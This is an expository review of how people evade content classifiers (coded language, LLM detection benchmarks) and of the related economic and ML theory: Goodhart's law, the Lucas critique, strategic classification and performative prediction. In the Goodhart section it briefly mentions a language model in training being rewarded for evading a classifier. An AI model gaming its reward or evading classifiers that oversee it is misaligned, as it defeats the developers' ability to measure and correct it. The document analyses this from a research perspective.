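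Another benchmark, *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026), found almost the opposite. It scored evasion and preserved meaning together for each message. Disguises that were revised after feedback and still readable by its measure got past seven large language models 80.3% of the time on average. A language model judged readability there too, but it only had to recognise the harmful intent, not restore each word. This seems closer to how people read, since they usually need only the gist. The 3% is probably a poor guide to how well a determined writer would do.

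### Language models as decoders

If a model can restore the original words, a platform could run its ordinary classifier on the restored text. In 2024, Fillies and Paschke sorted 69 known examples of algospeak into seven classes and used GPT-4 to recover their meanings, with encouraging results. But the terms came from published work, so GPT-4's training data may have included explanations of many of them, and recalling an explanation is easier than working out a new code.

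Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, tried to make detection depend less on known terms. Instead of a list of codes, they gave models a list of 11 mechanisms for hiding meaning, such as sound-alikes, abbreviations and emojis. They reasoned that new codes often reuse old mechanisms. For instance, "161" stands for AFA, or Anti-Fascist Action, because A and F are the first and sixth letters of the alphabet. It combines an abbreviation with a number code, so someone who knows both mechanisms could work it out without having seen it before. About 15% of the coded expressions in their data combined two or more mechanisms.

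Two annotators labelled 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, about 45% of which contained coded language. The list raised GPT-5.4's accuracy at recognising such posts from 78.5% to 84.3%, Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 82.2% to 83.2%, and DeepSeek V4's from 79.8% to 82.8%. Two older and narrower lists made all three models less accurate than no list, perhaps because a model given an incomplete list is more likely to overlook coded language that isn't on it.

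Two conventional classifiers, one trained on words and one on sequences of letters, each scored about 68% on posts whose keywords had not appeared in training, compared with 55% for always answering "no code". What a conventional classifier learns about some coded terms helps it little with others, and the language models did clearly better.

The models flagged more with the list. GPT-5.4 found 62% of the individual coded expressions, up from 48%, but the share of its flags that were correct fell from 79% to 71%. Firoozfar and colleagues suggest using the method for a first screening and warn against removing posts automatically based on its results. Even a correct flag shows only that a post contains coded language, so a second classifier or a person still has to judge whether the post breaks a rule.

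The models did worse on Chinese restaurant and hotel reviews from Wan and colleagues' dataset. In a sample of 800, about half of them coded, GPT-5.4 was right 58% of the time without the list and 70% with it. Sonnet 4.6 rose from 72% to 81%. The list needed no adaptation to Chinese, which supports the claim that the mechanisms are general. But GPT-5.4's 58% is barely better than guessing, so how well a model reads codes in English is a poor guide to how well it reads them in other languages.

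Wan and colleagues had tested somewhat older models themselves on the larger dataset of 7,744 reviews, 900 of them coded. The best, DeepSeek-V3.2, found 79% of the coded reviews, and 77% of its flags were correct. Codes are much rarer in ordinary reviews. Of 5,391 restaurant reviews that the researchers read without selecting for codes, only 19 (0.35%) contained any. At the same error rates, DeepSeek-V3.2 would find about 28 of the 35 coded reviews in every 10,000 ordinary ones and wrongly flag about 310 others, so only about one flag in twelve would be correct.

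### Codes newer than the model

None of these results shows how well a model handles a code that people coined after its training ended. Firoozfar and colleagues collected their posts between October 2025 and May 2026, but they found some of them by searching for known terms, and they say that samples separated in time are still needed. They also accept that someone would have to revise the list of mechanisms to cover a new mechanism, though not a new combination of old ones.

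The closest evidence concerns ordinary new words. In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) gathered 4,271 recent Korean words, dated each by its earliest known use, and tested 21 models on words from before and after each model's training cutoff. The table gives the average for the 13 commercial models.

| Task | Words from before the cutoff | Words from after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Define the word with no context | 34.7% | 11.1% |
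| Define it after seeing one sentence that uses it | 51.7% | 31.2% |
| Choose the right word for a gap from four options | 91.1% | 83.3% |

A single example of use nearly tripled the models' success with the newest words, but they still failed to define more than two thirds of them. In a comparison of five models, each could define only 13-30% of the words even from its own cutoff year, presumably because little text about those words existed yet. Web search narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Informal words were the hardest, and about half of those were blends and abbreviations, which leave out the parts of a word that would reveal its meaning.

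Codes meant to avoid a filter could be even harder for a model to understand. The sentences in KoAGE came mostly from ordinary writing, where the surrounding words often give clues to the meaning. A writer addressing only readers who already know a code can leave out the clues that a model would rely on. But a disguise has to resemble or suggest something its readers know, unlike an ordinary new word, which can name something entirely new.

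KoAGE also gives the model the word to define, but a moderator has to find the code first. *Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem for dog whistles, phrases that seem innocent to the public but carry a second, often hateful, meaning for insiders. Each system received a fifth of the known dog whistles in a collection of posts and had to find the rest. Existing methods scored below 6% on a measure that combines the share of terms found with the share of suggestions that were right. A new system built on language models scored 2 to 20 percentage points higher, depending on the collection.

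Even this test did not use codes newer than the models. The target terms came from collections that other researchers had already published, and one of the language models, Llama 3.1, dates from 2024, so its training data may have included some of them. A proper test would use codes that first appeared after the models' training cutoff and show the same messages to insiders, outsiders and models. It would also include harmless posts with equally odd wording, to check whether a model had deciphered the code or only detected unusual language.

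A model's disadvantage with a new code may not last, because a platform can collect the same posts and public explanations that readers learn the code from. But if the code is explained only in a private chat, insiders can read it long before the platform can.

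## Which regularities hold once people respond to the rule?

A classifier that learns new codes quickly still relies on a relation between wording and meaning that its targets can change again. It would be better to rely on something they can't change, or wouldn't want to. Governments have the same problem when they set policy using relations in past data, because people respond to the policy and those relations can change. Economists have argued since the 1940s about how to find relations that will still hold after people respond.

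### Relations that survive a change elsewhere

Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, used a car to illustrate the problem. Someone who tests a car on a flat, dry road can measure very accurately how its top speed depends on the position of the gas pedal. They can then use this relation to drive the car at a chosen speed on the same road. But the relation may fail as soon as any working part changes, and they learn nothing from it about how the engine works. The laws of friction and thermodynamics still hold whichever part changes.

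Haavelmo called a relation autonomous to the extent that it would still hold if other parts of the system changed. The relation between pedal and speed has little autonomy because it depends on many other relations holding at once. He called a relation "confluent" if it was derived by combining others, and pointed out that it is never more autonomous than the relations it comes from.

The probability that a message containing a certain word is spam is confluent in this sense. It depends on what spammers are selling, what their buyers understand, what other people write about and which filters are running. A change in any of these may change the probability.

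A relation can also persist for years without being autonomous, because nothing it depends on has changed. A long record of accuracy therefore doesn't show that a relation will survive a new policy. Haavelmo thought no purely mathematical procedure could show this either. Finding autonomous relations, which he called "an art", takes knowledge of how the system works.

He also explained why people working from past data are tempted to leave out factors they will need later. Relations in observed data often look simpler than theory predicts, because many things that could vary happen not to. Economists then drop the extra factors and cannot explain why the simple relation later stops holding. The same could happen with a spam filter. While every pill seller spells the drug's name correctly, the name alone identifies the messages, and the page where buyers pay adds no information. A training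 algorithm that penalizes complexity may therefore give the payment page no weight, even though that page would still be useful after the spelling changed.

### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

In the early 1970s central banks began trying to control inflation through the amount of money in the economy. Each bank tended to choose, from several measures of this amount, the one that had had the most stable relation with national income. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart recalls in a short account, *Goodhart's law*, that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, he remarked that a pattern found in past data usually breaks down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a joke, and says it rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

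Some of the decline would happen even if nobody responded to the target. A central bank that picks the most stable-looking of several relations is partly picking one that has been stable by chance. But this selection effect alone should leave the chosen relation about as unreliable as the others, not worse. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, describes more systematic evidence from Andersen (1985), who compared several developed countries and found that in each one the targeted measure had a different relation with the economy from the untargeted ones. The untargeted measures went through the same oil shock and inflation, so they serve as a comparison group, though an imperfect one because the banks did not choose their targets at random.

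The psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar point about social statistics in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). Campbell's law is that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor. The graduates who put faulty sentences into their theses to satisfy an AI detector caused both effects, making the detector's score less informative and their theses worse.

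The people who set the target may change their behaviour too. Goodhart notes that authorities like to show they have met their targets, and may therefore overlook manipulation. If a platform publishes the number of harmful posts its classifier has caught, it has a similar reason not to look hard for the ones it missed.

"Goodhart's law" has since become a name for almost any failure of a measure under pressure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms and acknowledge that these do not match what Goodhart originally discussed. The examples in the table are adapted to classifiers, except the teacher example, which comes from their paper.

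| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting on an imperfect measure also selects its errors | Some of the posts with the highest harm scores are posts the classifier overrated |
| Extremal | A relation learnt from ordinary cases fails in extreme ones | A classifier trained on short posts scores a very long one |
| Causal | The regulator's own action breaks the link between measure and goal | A teacher raises students' marks without teaching them anything |
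| Adversarial | Someone with different goals exploits the measure | A pill seller respells the drug's name |

Evasion belongs in the last row, which Manheim and Garrabrant divide further. In some cases the other party already has a conflicting goal, as the pill seller does. In others the regulator creates the conflict by offering a reward, as in the possibly untrue story of British officials in India who paid for dead cobras until people began breeding the snakes. A language model in training is closer to the cobra breeders, because the developer's own reward favours evading the classifier.

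More accurate measurement reduces the regressional effect, and training on a wider range of examples may reduce the extremal effect. Neither prevents a person from looking at the improved classifier and changing the message again.

### The Phillips curve

Goodhart had observed a pattern without explaining it. Lucas (1976) gave an explanation in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, with the Phillips curve as his main example.

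In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips reported that British wages between 1861 and 1957 rose faster when unemployment was low. Other economists found similar patterns and took this to mean that a government could have lower unemployment if it accepted higher inflation.

Lucas described an economy in which the pattern is real but doesn't offer the choice it seems to. His version uses output instead of unemployment, and output rises when unemployment falls. Sellers work in many separate markets, and each sees the price of their own product but not the general level of prices. When their price rises, demand for their product may have grown, in which case they should produce more. Or all prices may be rising, in which case the higher price will buy no more than before and they should produce the same amount. Since they can't tell which, they compromise and produce a little more.

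Averaged over all markets, this gives

output − normal output = w × β × (actual prices − expected prices),

with output and prices in logarithms, so that differences are roughly percentages. Here β is how strongly sellers respond to a price rise that they believe is particular to their product. The weight w is how far they believe it, and Lucas derives it as

w = τ² / (σ² + τ²),

where τ² is the variance of individual prices around the general level and σ² is the variance of the general level around what people expected. If general prices are usually predictable, σ² is small, and sellers treat most surprises as news about their own product.

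In the following example, which uses invented numbers, w × β is 0.5 and people have long expected 2% inflation.

| Situation | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Output compared with normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past year with high inflation | 2% | 4% | 1% above |
| Past year with low inflation | 2% | 0% | 1% below |
| First year of a 6% inflation policy | 2% | 6% | 2% above |
| Same policy once people expect it | 6% | 6% | Normal |

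An economist finds that in past years output rose by half a percentage point for each extra point of inflation. The government therefore chooses 6% inflation, expecting output to stay 2% above normal. In the first year it does, but then people come to expect 6% inflation and sellers stop mistaking general price rises for higher demand for their own goods. Output returns to normal while inflation stays at 6%.

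The government could surprise people again with 10%, but frequent surprises also weaken the response. If σ² and τ² are equal at first, w is one half. If the new policy then triples σ², w falls to one quarter, and a surprise of the same size raises output half as much.

Lucas expected β to be reasonably stable because it depends on technology, such as how well goods keep in storage, and on tastes, such as people's willingness to work more now and less later. He also saw no reason for τ² to vary systematically with government policy. Expected prices and σ² do vary with policy, so the curve economists had estimated mixed stable quantities with unstable ones.

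His general argument is that the equations in an economic model summarise people's decision rules, which people choose to suit their circumstances. A policy change alters those circumstances, so the equations will change too. Economists who accept this look to preferences, technology and resource constraints, often called "deep parameters", for what stays the same, and work out from them how people would decide under a new policy.

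Lucas stressed that good short-term forecasts are not evidence that a model can predict the effects of a new policy. In the example, the old relation fits every past year perfectly. Likewise, a classifier can score well on last month's posts and fail once a platform starts deleting whatever the classifier flags.

How people respond also depends on what they expect the policy to be. Lucas calculated that a tax credit for investment could have about 4.5 times the estimated effect if firms expected it to last a year or so instead of forever, since they would hurry to use it. He argued that nobody can predict the response when officials change policy without an announced pattern, so officials who want to predict it must take citizens "into their confidence". A platform that keeps its rule secret leaves people responding to rumours, as many video creators do, but publishing the rule helps those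 who want to get round it.

### What this suggests for classifiers

Lucas was writing about economic policy, so his argument applies to spam filters only by analogy. The frequencies of words in spam correspond to the Phillips curve. They result from decisions that senders made under an earlier filter, and a new filter gives senders a reason to decide differently. The candidates for deep parameters are the sender's aim, the need for readers to understand the message, and the manipulation cost of each feature.

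A developer could build the classifier on features that follow directly from the sender's aim, or use the aim and the costs to predict D(θ), the data that would appear under a classifier nobody has deployed yet.

The second use is harder for language than for Lucas's economy. His sellers choose one quantity, and he can calculate the best choice. A community that has lost a word can choose among many replacements, and a developer can't predict which one will catch on from a model of the community's aims. The developer may still be able to predict that the plain word will become rare and that members will be able to learn the replacement.

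### Can deep parameters shift too?

In *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique*, Glasner (2015) objects that Lucas's followers exempted their own models from his argument. Their models also assume an economy in equilibrium, where everybody's plans fit together. If the economy was closer to equilibrium when economists estimated the parameters than when they use them, the forecasts will be wrong. A commenter on the post adds that advertising changes preferences, research changes technology, and redistribution changes what people can afford.

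The regularities that a classifier might rely on can shift in the same ways. Software that rewrites every message differently makes messages easier to disguise. Readers who learn a code can understand messages that would once have confused them. A seller who finds pills too hard to advertise may switch to selling fake investments.

Haavelmo had anticipated this objection by calling autonomy "a highly relative concept". In *Equilibrium Counterfactuals*, Chemla and Hennessy (2019) quote a similar definition from the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who called a relation structural only relative to the changes someone has in mind. On this view, "people must be able to read the message" may hold after a new word filter is introduced but not after a new app starts decoding messages for its users. The objection defeats claims of permanent invariance, but a developer doesn't need permanence, since a feature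 that takes its targets years to change is still more useful than one they can change in an afternoon.

### Did the models built on deep parameters do better?

In *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) tested Lucas's critique. They estimated small models of the American economy on data from 1966 to 1997 and checked whether the parameters changed in October 1979, when the US Federal Reserve, under its new chairman Paul Volcker, changed how it conducted monetary policy. Two of the models were forward-looking, with explicit expectations and equations derived from the assumption that people make the best choices available. The other was backward-looking and predicted inflation and output from their own past values, the kind of model Lucas had warned about.

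The backward-looking model did better than the two forward-looking ones. Tests for a shift in its parameters in 1979, or at other known changes in policy, gave p-values from 0.19 to 0.66, which is no clear evidence of a shift. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the parameters had stayed the same.) The p-values were below one in ten million for the simpler forward-looking model and from 0.0015 to 0.049 for the one that allowed for persistent shocks. After 1979, the backward-looking model's inflation predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with actual inflation, against 0.64 for the better forward-looking model.

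Estrella and Fuhrer also found a shift in the backward-looking model (p = 0.019) when they searched for the date of the break instead of fixing it in advance. They concluded that "no model is strictly policy invariant". In *DSGE models and the Lucas critique*, Hurtado reports that most parameters drift in a newer type of model that economists designed to keep them stable.

One reply is that the tests were too weak. In *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, Lubik and Surico (2006) simulated an economy built so that the critique holds. When the simulated central bank changed its rule, the parameters of a backward-looking model changed, but the usual tests often missed this. Those tests assume that the variance of the model's random errors stays the same, and the policy change altered it too. After allowing for this, Lubik and Surico found that the critique mattered in both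 the simulated data and actual American data.

Their reply weakens the case for backward-looking models but does not support the forward-looking ones, which had failed even the weaker kind of test. An economist can be right that estimated relations depend on policy and still be wrong about what underlies them. A developer who reasons that some feature of spam is too hard for spammers to change is in the same position. The reasoning may be good, but it needs to be tested on real people under a changed rule, and a test that finds no change means little unless it could have detected one.

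### The modeller is part of the economy

Chemla and Hennessy point out that if people expect advice based on estimates of deep parameters to change policy, their behaviour already reflects the change. The estimates will be wrong if the adviser ignores this.

Chemla and Hennessy's example is the American corporate tax cut of 2017. Interest on debt reduces a company's tax bill, so debt is worth less to companies that expect lower taxes. A company that foresees the cut borrows little. An economist who assumes that companies expect the old tax rate to continue concludes that they borrow little because bankruptcy is very expensive. In Chemla and Hennessy's calculation, the economist overstates the cost of bankruptcy eightfold.

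A platform could make the same mistake in a trial. Suppose it blocks a word for two weeks to find out how hard the word is for spammers to replace. Spammers who know the trial will end may just wait. The platform then sees few replacements and concludes that the word is hard to replace, when the spammers only decided that a two-week block wasn't worth working around.

Chemla and Hennessy propose a remedy in which the economist starts with a provisional recommendation, estimates the parameter as if people expected that policy, works out the best policy given the estimate, and repeats until the recommendation stops changing. Under certain mathematical conditions, this removes the bias. But the method assumes that people forecast the policy correctly and that the economist knows how they would respond to it. Both assumptions are plausible for large companies and their taxes, but much less so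 for people who learn a platform's rules from rumours.

### Causes and correlates

The critique has a causal counterpart in the distinction between improvement and gaming. Changing a cause of the true label can change the label, whereas changing something that merely correlates with it cannot. Miller and colleagues make this precise by defining the improvement from a classifier f as

I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y],

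where Y is the true label and E is the average over the population. They count f as encouraging improvement if I(f) is positive, and gaming otherwise.

They then prove that designing a classifier to encourage improvement requires causal knowledge. The employer in the earlier example knows that open-source contributions and engineering skill go together, but not which causes which. Suppose a method took in past data and how hard each feature is to change, and always returned a rule that increases skill or reported that none exists. The employer could specify that contributions take no effort to change and that everything else is far too hard to change. If contributions cause skill, the method would find a rule that raises skill by getting people to contribute more. If skill causes contributions, no such rule exists, and the method would report that. Either result would show the direction of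 causation, which past data generally cannot show on their own, so the method must have had causal knowledge from another source.

The proof assumes that changing a cause can always improve its effect on average. Miller and colleagues say the proof does not show that the task is impossible, since experiments can supply the missing knowledge. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) describes later work that obtains this knowledge by experimenting while the system runs, or by using the published classifiers as a source of variation. Those methods could predict only quantities, not categories.

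How people respond depends on how hard each change is as well as on causation, as with the exam that makes people study. In Miller and colleagues' mathematical version, X causes the label Y, Y causes Z, and the classifier uses only Z. If changing X and Z together is easier than changing Z alone, people change both, and Y improves even though the classifier doesn't use any cause of Y.

For spam, the causal question is unusually simple because the answer follows from the definition. A sender who obtains the recipients' consent, or stops mailing in bulk, is no longer sending spam. If a classifier could observe consent and bulk directly, spammers could pass it only by ceasing to spam. But filters usually have to rely on correlates, some of which are much harder for spammers to give up than others.

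### A test for features

Before relying on a feature, a developer can ask whether changing it would defeat the evader's purpose. Suppose a mailing earns a pill seller $1,000. Misspelling the drug's name would lose a tenth of the buyers, and leaving out every way to order would lose all of them. Suppose too that the correctly spelled name and a way to order each appear in 95% of past pill spam and equally rarely in ordinary mail. These frequencies give no basis for training a filter to rely on one feature more than the other. But if the filter relies on the name, the seller can misspell it and still earn $900. If the filter could instead recognise every way of ordering pills, any mailing that evaded it would earn nothing.

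| Feature | Would changing it defeat the purpose? |
|---|---|
| Spelling of the drug's name | No, if buyers can still read it |
| Web address of the shop | No, because a new address works as well |
| Some way to order | Yes |
| Many messages from one account | No, because the seller can use many accounts |
| Many recipients in total | Yes, because few strangers buy |
| Exact spelling of a community's hashtag | No, if members can agree on another |
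| Some tag that newcomers can find | Yes, if the community wants to recruit |

Whether a regularity holds is often a matter of degree, and how hard it is to manipulate can be measured, as researchers did in an experiment in Kenya. It also depends on what those avoiding the classifier are trying to do. For example, an advertiser has to stay understandable to strangers, which a closed group can give up. A model in training may not have a purpose, so the equivalent question is whether changing to avoid the classifier would lower its reward for the task.

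The features that pass the test are also harder to observe. A filter can match a web address exactly, but to recognise "some way to order" it has to handle links, phone numbers, pictures of phone numbers and any new methods sellers adopt. Sellers must include a way to order, but they can still hide it from the software. The developer should therefore apply the test to the measurement the classifier uses, such as messages per account, as well as to the fact behind it.

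Passing the test doesn't make a feature good evidence of spam either. An honest shop's newsletter, like the pill seller's spam, needs many recipients and a way to order. A filter that relied on these features alone would block the newsletter, and the shop couldn't get it through without hurting its own business.

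## Does retraining on new data catch up?

Even a filter built on well-chosen features will rely partly on details that its targets can change. When they do, the developer can collect and label new messages, retrain the filter and deploy the new version. Fybish and Susnjak describe retraining as the main response to data that shift because of a model. Retraining works only if people label the new examples correctly, including those that got past the old filter. Even with perfect labels, the targets can respond to each new version, so its training data may be out of date soon after it goes live.

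Retraining can still converge to a stable rule, which is the best fit to the data that results from deploying it. A developer who deploys a stable rule, collects new data and retrains gets the same rule back. In terms of the distribution map, θ is stable if no other parameters have a lower risk on D(θ).

### A model with one feature

Suppose an online marketplace estimates its sellers' reliability from one feature, their review score. A seller's true reliability is y, and the score the seller would get by behaving naturally is x. For simplicity, x equals y and has a variance of 1. The marketplace predicts reliability by multiplying the observed score by a weight β and adding an intercept.

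Sellers respond by buying fake reviews, which raises their score from x to x + βg, where g is how easily a seller can manipulate reviews. The value of g varies between sellers independently of x, with variance v. A shift of βg is the best choice for a seller who gains β for each point added to the score and whose fake reviews cost (points added)²/(2g). Perdomo and colleagues simulate loan applicants who respond this way, except that all of them find manipulation equally easy.

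If every seller had the same g, fake reviews would raise all the scores equally and the intercept would absorb the shift. Differences in g make the scores less informative, because a high score may then belong to a reliable seller or to one who is good at buying reviews. In content moderation, people usually want a low score, so the shift is downward, but the results are the same.

When the marketplace retrains by least squares, the new weight is the covariance of score and reliability divided by the variance of the score. The covariance is 1 and the variance is 1 + vβ², where β is the old weight, so

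β(next) = 1 / (1 + vβ²).

If the intercept keeps up with the average shift, the expected squared error after sellers respond to a weight β is

(1 − β)² + vβ⁴.

The first term is the error from giving too little weight to real differences between sellers, and the second is the error from fake reviews. A marketplace that ignored reviews would have an error of 1. The table shows the case v = 1.

| Version | Weight | Error on its training data | Error after sellers respond |
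|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| Third | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Fourth | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Stable rule | 0.682 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The first version fits its training data perfectly, because those data come from before the fake reviews, but in use it is no better than ignoring reviews. The marketplace overcorrects by halving the weight it gives reviews. Sellers then buy fewer fake reviews, the scores look trustworthy again, and the marketplace raises the weight back up to 0.8. The swings get smaller until the weight settles at 0.682, where the error on the training data matches the error in use.

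### When the weight never settles

When the weight is near its stable value β, each retraining multiplies the remaining gap by about −2(1 − β). The factor is negative, so the new weight lands on the other side of β. The gap shrinks only if β is above one half, which requires v to be below 4.

When v = 10, the weight ends up alternating between 0.887 and 0.113. The heavier rule has an error of 6.21 and the lighter one 0.79, so the marketplace averages 3.5, far worse than if it had ignored reviews. The marketplace can't detect this problem in its training data. Hardly anyone buys reviews while the lighter rule is in force, so the heavier rule's estimated error on those data is only 0.11.

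A stable rule exists here too, with a weight of 0.393 and an error of 0.61, but retraining moves away from it unless the initial rule is exactly the stable one.

### Damping the cycle

One way the marketplace can stop the swings is to train each version on the data from all earlier rounds, not only the latest. With v = 10 and a separate intercept for each round, the weights are then 1, 0.17, 0.23, 0.27 and 0.30, and they keep rising slowly towards 0.393. The drawback for a spam filter is that the newest spellings make up a shrinking share of its training data.

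Another way is regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights to the training objective. Developers normally use it to stop a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that it can also control a model's influence on its own data. In Hardt's model, the outcome is the sum of a stable signal that the predictions cannot affect and a multiple b of the model's last prediction. For example, the time people spend watching a video depends on its quality and on how prominently the platform displays it. With a penalty of strength δ, retraining converges when b is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty makes it converge however strong the influence is. If clicks are 90% display position and 10% quality, retraining eventually ranks the videos by quality, although the predicted numbers may be far off.

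Hardt's theorem doesn't cover the marketplace, because fake reviews change the relation between score and reliability in a more complicated way. But a penalty of δβ² can prevent cycling there too. It raises the threshold for cycling from v = 4 to v = 4(1 + δ)³, so when v = 10 any δ above about 0.36 is enough. With δ = 0.5 the weight settles at 0.36, and the error of 0.58 is slightly lower than the stable rule's. A very large penalty would push the weight towards zero, which means ignoring reviews. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, similarly warn that regularising strongly enough to force convergence can eliminate the solutions worth having.

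### The convergence theorem

Perdomo and colleagues proved a general result about when retraining settles. It has three conditions.

- The distribution map is ε-sensitive, so the data move at most ε times as far as the parameters.
- The loss is s-smooth. Each example pulls the parameters in some direction during training, and changing the example by some distance changes this pull by at most s times as much.
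- The loss is c-strongly convex. As a function of the parameters it is shaped like a bowl whose curvature is at least c everywhere, so there is one clear minimum and a small extra pull cannot move it far.

If ε is less than c/s, retraining converges to a unique stable rule, and after k rounds

distance from the stable rule ≤ (εs/c)ᵏ × initial distance.

The proof compares two models before and after retraining. If the models differ by a distance d, the data that result from deploying them differ by at most εd, so the gradients of the average loss at any given parameters differ by at most sεd. Because the loss has curvature c, the retrained models differ by at most sεd/c. If sε/c is one half, each round of retraining at least halves the distance, and seven rounds reduce it to less than 1% of its original value.

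Perdomo and colleagues also show that if any one of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the loss is linear, so it is not strongly convex, and the parameter flips between −1 and 1 however weakly the data respond. Two of the most common losses, squared error and log loss, are not strongly convex for every example unless the developer adds a penalty. Retraining can still settle when a condition fails. The marketplace uses squared error without a penalty and settles when v is below 4.

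Anagnostides and colleagues show that when ε is too large, finding the stable rule by any method is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game from which no player gains by deviating alone. Nobody knows an efficient method for that, and one probably doesn't exist. The result holds even when the loss is quadratic and the data respond linearly. But it concerns the worst case with many parameters. The marketplace has only one parameter, so anyone who knows v can find its stable weight by solving β + vβ³ = 1.

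### Settling is not the same as doing well

In the table, the second and fourth versions both had lower errors than the stable rule. Retraining still replaced them because each looked improvable on the data that resulted from using it.

The rule with the lowest risk on its own data is the commitment rule, which the literature on performative prediction calls performatively optimal. In the marketplace it has a smaller weight than the stable rule. Perdomo and colleagues prove that

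distance between the stable and commitment rules ≤ 2Lε/c,

where L is the most that the loss can change when an example moves by one unit. If people barely respond, ε is small, the two rules nearly coincide and retraining is a good way to find both. If people respond strongly, the bound allows the rules to be far apart. In the worst cases the stable rule even has the highest risk of all, as Farina and Perdomo (2026) note in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*.

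A developer can check whether a rule is stable by training on current data and seeing if the result is the same rule. No such check exists for the commitment rule, because current data show only how people behave under the current rule. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable rules to echo chambers, since the data collected under a stable rule never contradict it. If a moderation team's filter stops changing when retrained, it may be a good filter, or it may have faults that don't show up in the data it produces.

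Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a model can achieve low risk by learning, or predicting people well as they are, and by steering, or changing people so that they are easier to predict. If a filter's error rate falls because its targets have left and everyone else has begun to write in the same cautious way, the improvement came partly from steering. Whether that is a success depends on what the platform wanted, which the error rate does not show.

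### Sudden jumps

The theorem assumes that a small change in the classifier causes only a small change in the data. This assumption often fails when someone acts only on scores that fall on one side of a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo cite schools in Wisconsin that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, and the actual graduation rate jumps at that cutoff.

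Spam filters have cutoffs too. A seller who sends one template to a million people gains nothing from lowering the template's score unless it drops below the cutoff. If a small update to the filter pushes the template over the cutoff, the seller rewrites it and a million messages change at once. A large number of unconnected people, who vary in how hard they find it to evade the filter, would probably respond more smoothly, since only a few would be near the cutoff at any time. But a community that agrees on a new hashtag behaves more like the single seller.

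Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which no rule is stable because the outcome jumps at a threshold. A model predicts a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half, and 1 otherwise. Retraining on the latest outcome makes the predictions alternate between 1 and 0, and every prediction is as wrong as possible. Predicting the average of all past outcomes works much better. Starting from 0, the next predictions are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 1/2, and they approach one half, which is the best prediction.

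Farina and Perdomo generalise this to learning methods whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, which include several standard ones. If a developer runs such a method and then picks at random among all the versions it produced, the resulting mixture is close to stable, however the data change in response. A mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture brings about.

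The proof needs no limit on jumps, but the mixture stays stable once deployed only if people respond to the model drawn. That assumption is reasonable for students, whose school acts on one prediction. But spammers usually write their messages before they know which filter will read them, so they would respond to the mixture as a whole, and the data could differ from anything the developer saw while deploying the versions one at a time.

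The number of deployments is another obstacle. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) observe that a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of examples a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their method finds a stable mixture in roughly d × log(1/a) deployments, where d is the number of parameters and a the allowed error, and they prove that for small a no method can do much better in the worst case. For a modest filter with 1,000 parameters and an allowed error of 0.001, the formula gives about 7,000 deployments, which would take 140 years at fifty a year. Real responses are surely easier to handle than the worst case, but a developer who relies on that is still making an assumption about how people respond.

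### Memory of past rules

D(θ) also assumes that people respond to each classifier as if it were the first. Kehrenberg and colleagues survey models in which the new data depend on the old data as well as on the classifier. In one of them,

new data = λ × old data + (1 − λ) × D(θ),

so in each round a share λ of the population carries on as before and the rest respond to the latest rule.

This kind of memory makes retraining easier. Suppose v = 10 in the marketplace and the average of g is zero. If half of the sellers respond in each round, the weights are 1, 0.17, 0.27, 0.37 and 0.39, and they no longer cycle. Having only a tenth of the sellers lag behind is just enough to stop the cycle. The slow sellers have the same effect as training on older data, because they keep the marketplace from training on a population that has entirely switched from one behaviour to another.

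But in this model, people who face an old classifier again gradually return to their old behaviour, whereas people don't gradually forget the codes they have learnt. Similarly, v in the marketplace grows as sellers learn where to buy reviews and does not shrink again. With v = 2, retraining would settle at a weight of 0.59, but if v later rose to 10, the same procedure would begin to cycle.

Farina and Perdomo extend their result to data that depend in any way on the whole history of deployed models. For such data, they have only the weaker guarantee that no single fixed model would have done much better on average over the same data. But the evaders would have written different messages under a different filter.

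### Changes between updates

In the standard theory, people respond once to a new classifier and then wait for the next. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the theory doesn't specify how long the response takes, and that it may take hours for drivers using a navigation app or years for loan applicants.

In *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026), a share α of the data comes from an outside source that doesn't depend on the classifier, and the rest follows D(θ). The outside share makes convergence easier by raising the limit on ε from c/s to c/((1 − α)s). But if the outside source changes, the stable rule moves with it. Lee and Zrnic prove that the total extra error from retraining, compared with using the current stable rule in every round, grows at most in proportion to the total distance the stable rule moves. Retraining therefore works when drift is slow but may fail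 when changes are fast and unpredictable.

One experiment used credit records of 30,000 people, with simulated responses to the classifier and a simulated outside group. When the outside group's average features jumped at random in every round, retraining did better the faster that group's share shrank. When the group's features stayed the same, retraining did better the longer its share remained large.

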